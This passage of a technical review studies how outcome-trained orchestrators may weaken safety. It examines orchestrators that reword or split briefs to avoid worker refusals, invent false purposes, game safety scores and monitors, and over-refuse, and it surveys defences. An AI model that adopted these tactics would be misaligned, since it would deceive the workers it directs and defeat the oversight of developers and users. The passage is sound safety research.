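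Rewarding ability alone had no significant effect on safety. This mode most resembles ordinary outcome training, so the result counts against the idea that any pressure to perform better makes a system less safe. However, the ability tests were questions about reading, science and general knowledge, which gave the model little reason to refuse. The experiment therefore didn't create the situation in the relocation argument, where refusing reduces the reward.

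Rewarding safety as well raised safety scores considerably. The safest of the seven hand-written scaffolds that started the search scored 40.8 out of 100 for safety. The scaffolds that Rosser and Foerster selected from three separate runs scored 86.0, 84.4 and 49.2, an average relative improvement of 79.4%. Ability stayed about the same or improved slightly in most comparisons. But Rosser and Foerster also found that scaffolds could game the safety score by declining any question outside their field. One scaffold scored 95.2 for safety but only 49.6 on a test of helpfulness where the original scaffolds had scored at least 85.

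The search that rewarded harm is harder to interpret. Its most harmful scaffold scored 81.6 for harm, compared with 76.8 for the most harmful original, each with a margin of error of 4.8 points. The measurements also varied between experiments. An original scaffold that gives the model different roles scored 18.0 for safety in one experiment and 46.4 for harm in the other, although the two scores should add up to about 100. The 4.8-point gap is therefore weak evidence that the search found a more harmful scaffold than the originals. In the same run, the scaffold that was best at reading comprehension scored 26.0 for harm, lower than any of the originals.

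These results suggest that the reward matters more than whether the weights change. The same kind of search around a fixed model had little effect on safety when safety didn't affect the score, and a large effect when it did. An orchestrator's effect on safety would then depend largely on whether refusals affect the score during training.

### Are there refusals in the training tasks?

In many published systems, workers probably refuse very few requests during the orchestrator's training, so the orchestrator has little chance to learn to avoid refusals. The Conductor's training set, for example, had 960 problems in mathematics, coding and general reasoning, and a worker would have little reason to refuse any of them.

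In the two-wordings example, suppose the worker sometimes declines a brief in only 1% of the tasks, and the two wordings work equally well in the rest. The average incentive is then a hundred times weaker. After 200 steps, p has risen only to about 0.54, and the orchestrator needs about 4,400 steps to reach 90%.

The incentive could reverse if the vague brief succeeds less often in the other 99% of tasks. A drop of one percentage point there produces a loss of 0.0099 averaged over all tasks, more than three times the average gain of 0.003 from avoiding refusals. Such a drop is plausible, because vague briefs led Anthropic's early research workers to duplicate each other's searches. Ordinary pressure for good results can therefore favour clear briefs, which also make it easier for a worker to recognise a harmful job.

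But this calculation assumes that the orchestrator uses the same mix of wordings for every task. A capable model could learn to be vague only when a task resembles those that workers decline. Writing clear briefs for other tasks would then not weaken this habit, although the model would still have few chances to learn it.

Refusals are more likely in work on security, medicine or biology, where legitimate requests can look dangerous, but they can also affect ordinary benchmarks. According to a footnote in Moonshot AI's announcement of Kimi K3, when Claude Fable 5 refuses a request in one coding benchmark, the software automatically passes it to Claude Opus 4.8. Moonshot doesn't say how often this happened. The fallback is a product feature, not learned behavior, but the benchmark counts the second model's work towards the score. An orchestrator with both models in its pool would likewise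 be rewarded when the second model completed a request that the first had refused.

Developers could measure how common this is by counting worker refusals in training rollouts and checking how often the orchestrator still got a high reward. If a worker never refuses, or if refusals make no difference to the reward, the relocation argument is weak for that training run.

### From harmless tasks to harmful ones

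Even if an orchestrator learns to avoid refusals, it may learn this only on legitimate work, where avoiding them is often good. Suppose a worker declines to look up the lethal dose of a painkiller, and the orchestrator explains that a hospital needs the figure for its treatment guidelines. If that's true, the new brief gives the worker information it should have had from the start.

The reward doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true, so an orchestrator that learns to add a reassuring purpose could invent one. Asawa and colleagues saw something similar early in training, when their advisors made up user preferences, but these disappeared later because they led to low scores. An invented purpose that persuades a worker would get a high score, so training wouldn't correct it.

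Learned ways of delegating carry over to new tasks. The Conductor beat the best single model on three benchmarks absent from its training, though by at most 2.7 points. The advisors also worked with models they had never advised. But none of these experiments tested transfer from harmless tasks to harmful ones, and an orchestrator might treat the two differently. It may recognise a harmful request and decline before it writes any brief. Or it may accept the request but tell the workers its purpose openly, because it learned to reassure them only about legitimate jobs.

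An orchestrator may learn to divide tasks into small, self-contained briefs because workers complete them more reliably. On a harmful task, such briefs would also hide the purpose, and most capable agents accept harmless-looking parts of jobs that they would refuse as a whole. The system could therefore become less safe without the orchestrator learning anything about refusals.

### The orchestrator's own refusals

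Freezing the workers doesn't protect the orchestrator's safety training, since all the updates go to the orchestrator's weights. This may be the more serious problem, because in many systems only the orchestrator sees the user's whole request, so it has the best chance of recognising a harmful purpose.

The earlier studies of single agents apply more directly to the orchestrator than to the workers, because the orchestrator is a single model trained on task rewards. They give reason for concern but don't suggest that its refusals will necessarily collapse. Yang and colleagues found that search training made queries more harmful but hardly changed written refusals. A brief is more like a query than a reply to the user, so an orchestrator's briefs could become less safe while it still refuses plainly harmful requests in chat.

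*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, sentiment or coding data made two older 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, comply with more harmful requests. The paper treats this as a case of a model forgetting earlier training. Reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting, so the size of the effect may not carry over to it. But developers who first train on supervised examples of good orchestration, as Chen and colleagues did, may weaken the orchestrator's refusals before reinforcement learning begins.

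Another possible cause is training on harmless requests that the model initially refuses. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) rewrites harmless requests so that a safety-trained model tends to decline them, pairs them with ordinary helpful answers, and examines when learning to comply carries over to harmful requests. Something similar could happen to an orchestrator if its training includes legitimate tasks that look suspicious, because it would get a low score each time it declined one.

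If training changes both the orchestrator's refusals and the wording of its briefs, the effects multiply. Suppose an orchestrator refuses 90% of harmful requests and a worker refuses 90% of the briefs that get through, so 1% of the requests succeed. If training lowers the orchestrator's refusal rate to 80%, and the new wording of its briefs lowers the worker's to 50%, then 10% succeed. This calculation assumes the two refusals are independent. In practice, a request that gets past the orchestrator may be more likely to get past the worker too, so more than 1% could succeed even before training.

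### Kimi K2.5 and K3

Moonshot's Kimi models are the most prominent released systems whose orchestrators learned with frozen workers, and several tests have found weaknesses in the models' safety. K2.5 did poorly with tools in tests by Takehi and colleagues and by Cartagena and Teixeira, but both groups tested it as a single agent.

The main official source on K3 is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the news site Forkast, the assessment concluded that K3's safeguards "did not prevent" it from attempting cyberattacks in a simulated environment. K3 also helped develop exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) "without pushback". Forkast notes that the findings are preliminary and have wide margins of error.

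Moonshot's warning about K3's "excessive proactiveness" seems closer to what outcome rewards might teach an orchestrator, because an overly proactive model could be quick to work around a worker's refusal. But a single agent could learn the same tendency from long, difficult tasks.

None of these findings isolates the effect of training an orchestrator. Both models went through many kinds of training, and they may have had weak refusals before they learned to delegate. The published tests don't compare a Kimi model before and after its swarm training. A low refusal rate in the finished model could therefore come from too little safety training at the start, from agent training in general, or from learning to direct workers.

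To separate these causes, Moonshot could test the checkpoints from just before and just after orchestrator training with the same frozen workers and harmful tasks, counting how often each orchestrator refuses and how often the workers refuse its briefs. Outsiders can't run this test on K2.5 because Moonshot released only one post-trained checkpoint.

### One changing model and readable briefs

Freezing the workers may make the safety problem easier to monitor, even if it only moves the problem to the orchestrator. When a developer trains only the orchestrator, only that model needs new safety tests after each update, and earlier tests of the workers remain useful. With co-training, any worker may have changed too, and a new orchestrator can affect each one differently.

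People can also read the text through which the orchestrator influences a frozen worker. A developer can save every brief and check whether it leaves out or misrepresents the purpose of the user's request. Developers can't inspect changes to a co-trained worker's weights this way.

Asawa and colleagues provide some evidence that outcome training keeps this text understandable. Their advisors' suggestions were vague and general at first but became clear and specific with training. In one software project, for example, the trained advisor told the agent to search the files directly instead of listing them. The advice also helped models from other companies, which suggests that the advisors weren't using a private code. However, the training runs were short, the advisors were small, and clear advice was what earned the reward. Briefs might develop differently if the orchestrator had to hide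 something from a worker.

A harmful task can be divided into readable briefs that each look harmless, as in Kothamasu and colleagues' tests, so a monitor needs to see the user's request and all the briefs together. Kimi's swarm can use up to 300 workers on one task, too many for people to check routinely, so developers would have to use another model as the monitor. If they also used its verdicts in the reward, the orchestrator could learn to write briefs that pass its checks.

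*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Its agent improves by rewriting its own code while its model stays fixed, and the paper considers it a strong protection that people can read everything the agent does. For systems that also update their weights, it calls such observation "clearly inadequate" on its own. A trained orchestrator is such a system, even if all its workers are frozen.

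Readable briefs are most useful for comparing checkpoints. A developer can give the old and new orchestrators the same harmless and harmful tasks, then look for briefs that no longer state the task's purpose, explanations the user never gave, and work that has moved to less cautious models. The developer can also measure the change directly by sending both sets of briefs to the same frozen worker. If the worker refuses fewer of the new briefs for the harmful tasks, the new orchestrator makes the system less safe.

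## Methods that preserve safety behaviour during training

Comparing an orchestrator's briefs from before and after training can reveal that it has become less safe, but only after training has changed its weights. Developers can also try to prevent the change by altering the reward, the training data or which weights training updates. Most of the evidence comes from single models, so applying it to orchestrators and workers is an inference.

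### SafeSearch

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2026) trained search agents to be useful and safe at the same time. They first measured how harmful the agents were without the safety training. The table shows their results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The mixed set has 919 harmful requests from several benchmarks, StrongREJECT has 313, and the jailbreaks are 500 harmful requests disguised, for example, as role play.

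| Version of the model | Harmful answers, mixed set (%) | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT (%) | Harmful answers, jailbreaks (%) | Correct answers, HotpotQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 16.2 | 14.3 | 81.7 | 19.7 |
| With a search tool | 29.1 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 28.1 |
| Trained to answer correctly | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 | 38.3 |
| SafeSearch | 6.7 | 3.3 | 15.6 | 39.8 |

On the mixed set, most of the increase in harm came from adding the search tool. Training for correct answers did more damage to the 3-billion-parameter model, whose share of harmful answers on that set rose from 39.8% to 51.4%. Training also made the agents search more often and send more unsafe queries. Outside the jailbreak set, answers were most often harmful when the agent had sent an unsafe query, although this is only a correlation.

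SafeSearch mixes 79,168 factual questions with 12,204 requests from a collection of jailbreak data. A factual question earns 1 for a correct answer. For a request from the safety data, the reward for a well-formatted response is

r = 0.5 × (s + 0.01 Σₜ 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ vₜ)

where s is −1.5 if the final answer is unsafe and otherwise a helpfulness rating from 1 to 4. The value vₜ is +1 if query number t is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe. An unsafe answer therefore earns about −0.75, and a bare refusal, which would presumably get a helpfulness rating of 1, earns about 0.5. A safe answer with the top rating earns about 2. With this reward, refusing beats complying, and offering a safe alternative beats both. When a user asked for the most effective methods of discrimination, for example, the trained model declined, searched for ways to combat discrimination, and described those.

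SafeSearch made the 7-billion-parameter model much safer without reducing its accuracy. The smaller model improved less on jailbreaks, where its rate of harmful answers fell from 88.6% to 48.9%.

The query term is tiny and subtracts less than 0.02 for one unsafe query. Yet when Zhan and colleagues removed it, harmful answers from the larger model rose to 10.2%, 9.5% and 23.8% on the three sets, and its safe answers became less helpful. They tried several weights for the term, and every positive one gave better results than zero. The term may matter because the model receives this reward at the end of the query, which assigns credit more precisely than the final score does.

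Much of the improvement came from searching less. On StrongREJECT, the agent trained only for correct answers searched on 68.6% of requests, while the SafeSearch agent searched on 4.9%. These agents could decide whether to search, so a worker instructed to search first might benefit less. The same judge model scored safety in training and testing, so the agent may have partly learned what that judge accepts.

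SafeSearch suits workers best because they do the searching. A developer could train a worker with SafeSearch and then freeze it, or include the safety requests in co-training. A developer could also train an orchestrator with a similar reward, like the penalty on vague briefs described earlier, based on its briefs instead of search queries.

### What a KL penalty can protect

SafeSearch, LEAD-RL and the search experiments by Yang and colleagues all include a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as a model moves away from a reference copy. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is there to stop a model exploiting errors in a learned reward model, so preserving refusals isn't its main purpose.

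In Yang and colleagues' main experiments, a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 didn't stop search queries from becoming more harmful. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* also includes a partial test of a stronger KL penalty. The researchers raised the coefficient to 0.01 in the runs that added a second penalty, on harmful internal states. In one control run, they measured the internal states along a random direction, and the second penalty never applied. That apparently left only the stronger KL penalty, and the model recovered none of its search safety.

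A rough calculation shows why such coefficients do so little. Suppose a model complies with a suspicious request 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. Under Cho and colleagues' formula, given earlier, training that reaches the best possible result multiplies the odds of complying by e^(1/β). With β at 0.001, refusals disappear. The penalty for always complying is only 0.001 × ln(100), or about 0.005.

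To keep refusals at 90%, β would have to be about 0.42, because the odds of complying could then rise only elevenfold, from 1:99 to 1:9. But this limit also applies to useful behaviour. If one search strategy always works and all others fail, and the model starts out using it on 10% of tasks, training could raise that to only 55%. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) makes the related point that, with a KL penalty, a model near its optimum has to give up some reward to make bad outputs rarer.

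Real training runs may stop long before the optimum, so the losses could be smaller than this calculation suggests. Cho and colleagues used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter model and 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model, yet harmful answers rose more in the larger model. All their comparisons include the penalty, so they can't show how much it helped. Shenfeld and colleagues' results without a KL penalty suggest that much of the protection comes from training a model on its own attempts.

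The reference copy is often the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. If that stage made the model refuse less often, the penalty preserves the change. Wu and colleagues started all their reinforcement learning runs from such a checkpoint. A developer could instead use the original chat model as the reference and add harmful requests that carry no task reward. On those requests, only the penalty would act on the model, pulling its answers back towards the original's.

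*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes a more selective penalty for supervised fine-tuning. It applies the KL term to the tokens that matter most for safety, so the rest of the response can change more freely. In principle, this avoids the conflict in the calculation above. The training tasks are sentiment classification, news classification and mathematics problems, so the paper doesn't test the method on agents.

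When the workers are frozen, only the orchestrator needs a KL penalty. *PARSER* (2026), for example, includes one when it trains a lead agent to direct frozen models that each read part of a long text.

### Mixing safety examples into agent training

About 13% of SafeSearch's training examples are safety data. Zhan and colleagues mixed them in from the start because earlier work had found that training a model for safety after training it for usefulness could make it less useful.

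A model also needs enough ordinary tasks. When Yang and colleagues trained a search model only on 32,000 harmful requests, with their internal penalty and no task reward, it either stopped searching or sent the word "query" to the search engine. Training on ordinary questions alone worked about as well as adding 8,000 harmful requests to them. Harmful examples are therefore not always necessary if another part of the reward discourages harmful searches.

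The examples also have to cover enough kinds of harm. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning with a separate constraint for each example, requiring the model to be likely to refuse each harmful request and unlikely to refuse each harmless one. In early experiments, constraints based on one safety dataset didn't generalise, and the researchers switched to a larger one with 330,000 examples in 14 categories. They identified refusals by opening phrases such as "I cannot". This method would miss cases where a model writes a refusal but makes the harmful tool call anyway.

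Some of the workers' safety examples should look like briefs from the orchestrator, with the system prompt and tools the worker will have when deployed. The reward for these examples has to be separate from the team's, so that a correct refusal doesn't lose credit when the final answer is incomplete. The orchestrator's examples need to include harmful requests like those users might send.

### MAGIC: joint training for safety

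Joint training of several models rarely addresses safety. Zhang's survey includes a chart of what each group of methods addresses. The groups that contain MATPO, M-GRPO, Dr. MAS and WideSeek-R1 have no mark under safety.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trained two models against each other to make one of them safer. The attacker rewrites requests to get them past the defender, which has to refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest. The researchers first taught the attacker 20 ways of rewriting requests, because an ordinary chat model often refused the task. They then alternately trained each model while freezing the other, using GRPO on 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests. The defender's reward depends on whether its answer is safe and whether it correctly refused or answered. The attacker gets the opposite of that reward, plus a bonus or penalty for its format.

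Wen and colleagues compared the full method with simpler versions on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo.

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded (%) | Harmless jailbreak-like requests answered (%) | Other harmless requests answered (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
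| Fixed harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7 | 49.6 | 99.6 | 34.5 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Attacker and defender both trained | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

Training on fixed harmful requests stopped most jailbreaks, but the model then refused about half of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. A worker that did this would be of little use for security research. Training both the attacker and the defender let slightly more jailbreaks through than freezing the attacker did, but the defender answered more harmless requests and kept nearly all of its general helpfulness.

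The benefits varied with the model and the kind of attack. The 14-billion-parameter defender let through 7.6% of the jailbreaks, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 38.1 to 31.0 and it answered fewer harmless requests. Against attacks spread over several turns, the smaller defender failed on 85.4% of harmful requests, down from 94.9% before training, where a request counted as a failure if any of ten strategies worked.

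The same judge model supplied the safety rewards and scored most of the tests. The improvement was smaller in tests that used GPT-4o as the judge and outside attack methods. The success rate of one attack, TAP, fell from 63.8% to 35.6%.

Wen and colleagues also prove that, at the ideal solution of their game, every answer the defender gives is safe. The proof assumes that a safe reply always exists and that the defender gives the best possible response to every prompt. They say large language models generally can't reach an exact solution, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a trained defender is safe.

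MAGIC was tested only in chat, but a developer could adapt it to workers by training the attacker to write misleading briefs. The worker would then practise on the kinds of wording that an orchestrator might discover, and the developer could freeze the worker before training the real orchestrator. This approach requires training a second model and risks over-refusal. If a brief contains too little information to reveal the harm, the training might teach the worker to refuse ordinary work.

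### A small adapter for each role

Adapters offer a middle course between freezing and co-training. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), developers leave a weight matrix W unchanged and train two much smaller matrices, B and A. The model then uses

W + αBA

where α sets the strength of the adapter. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and an adapter of rank 8, the two small matrices have 65,536 weights between them, about 0.4% as many as W. A developer could train one adapter for the orchestrator's role and another for the worker's, and load whichever one the current role needs.

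The main safety benefit is that developers can undo the change. With α at 0, the model has exactly its original weights, so a system could train only the orchestrator's adapter and switch it off whenever the model acts as a worker. The deployed workers would then match the frozen workers used in training, without the need for a second copy of a very large model. Developers can also run the same brief with the adapter on and off to measure how it affects refusals. Intermediate values of α may trade some skill for safer behaviour, but developers would have to test both skill and safety at each setting.

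A co-trained worker that uses its adapter has no such guarantee. Its base weights are unchanged, but the adapter changes its outputs, possibly including its refusals. Yang and colleagues changed a model's queries by pushing its internal state along a single direction, and a rank-8 adapter has enough capacity to learn a similar shift. Gulati and Raval's experiment also suggests that training a small fraction of a model's parameters can do a lot of damage. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* adds a safety penalty when training rank-8 adapters, so it doesn't rely on their small size alone to preserve safety.

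### The case for limits outside the model

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training agents to refuse is the wrong approach to harmful actions. If a model writes instructions for a crime, the harm is in the text, and refusing prevents it. A command to delete an account may be harmless or serious depending on what the user authorised, and the command itself doesn't contain that information. Li and Zhao therefore want agents to satisfy

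auth(a) ⊆ A

where auth(a) is the authority that action a uses and A is the authority the user granted. They also want the agent to complete the task and to ignore instructions planted by attackers. A refusal score can't show whether an agent stayed within its authority. An agent that opens a whole account when one folder would do gets the same score as one that opens only the folder.

Their evidence comes from three of their earlier studies:

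- **Single requests:** Models trained to resist planted instructions learned to react to surface features. Adding one word associated with attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%, and accuracy on harmless tasks from unfamiliar topics fell by up to 40%.
- **Tasks with many steps:** Models with this training failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. They could also be easier to attack. In one kind of attack, a trained model carried out account deletions 78% of the time, although the original model refused.
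- **Ordinary tool use:** Frontier models without this training often used more authority than they needed. They stayed within the minimum from start to finish on fewer than 15% of requests. One reason is that the broader tools often required less information, which made them easier to call.

Li and Zhao conclude that training can't make actions safe. They propose that software outside the model check each action against the user's permissions, then allow it, narrow it or ask a person. Training the orchestrator or the workers doesn't weaken this check, so it is attractive whether or not the workers are frozen.

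The evidence is stronger for this check than for giving up on training. The first two studies concern planted instructions, so they don't show that training models to refuse users' harmful requests fails. The third shows that models often use too much authority by default, but the earlier experiments by Cartagena and Teixeira and by Shen suggest that instructions and penalties can reduce this.

Permissions also leave gaps, because a research worker may need only permission to search and read, which is enough to help plan a crime. When Zhan and colleagues used a filter to block unsafe queries from the agent trained for correct answers, the agent's harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell only from 36.3% to 31.1%. Removing unsafe documents helped even less. A model can write harmful text from memory or from harmless pages, so it still needs to refuse harmful requests. Li and Zhao accept refusal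 training for harmful text.

A user can also misuse their legitimate authority, for example by sending threats from their own email account. Checking each worker's permissions separately can't stop workers from jointly leaking private files, as described earlier. Preventing that requires limits on where information can go, as well as on what each worker can do.

Li and Zhao list delegation as an open problem because it is unclear how a user's permissions should pass to workers. Letting the orchestrator decide is risky under an outcome reward. A worker is more likely to fail with too few permissions than with too many, so training could teach the orchestrator to grant more than a task needs. The user or developer should set an upper limit that the orchestrator can lower but not raise. Even then, it may be hard to predict which permissions an open-ended research task requires, and strict checks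 will sometimes block legitimate work.

### Comparing the methods

Developers can combine several of these methods. For example, they could train a worker with a safety reward, freeze it, train the orchestrator through an adapter, and enforce permissions in software. The last column of the table shows how strong the evidence is that each method would protect safety in a system of orchestrators and workers.

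| Method | Best target | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSearch's reward | Workers that search | Safety data and a judge model | Moderate: large gains in two small search agents |
| KL penalty | Any model in training | Slower learning if strong | Weak: common settings didn't protect search queries |
| Mixed-in safety examples | Both roles | Broad data, risk of over-refusal | Moderate: good results in search agents as part of SafeSearch |
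| MAGIC's attacker | Workers that receive misleading briefs | A second model, possible loss of helpfulness | Weak to moderate: strong results, but only in chat |
| Role adapters | Both roles, especially an orchestrator that shares a base model with its workers | Switching adapters, possibly less skill | Certain to restore the original weights when off, weak when on |
| External permissions | Both roles, for actions with tools | Defining permissions, blocked legitimate work | Strong in principle for forbidden actions, weak for harmful text |
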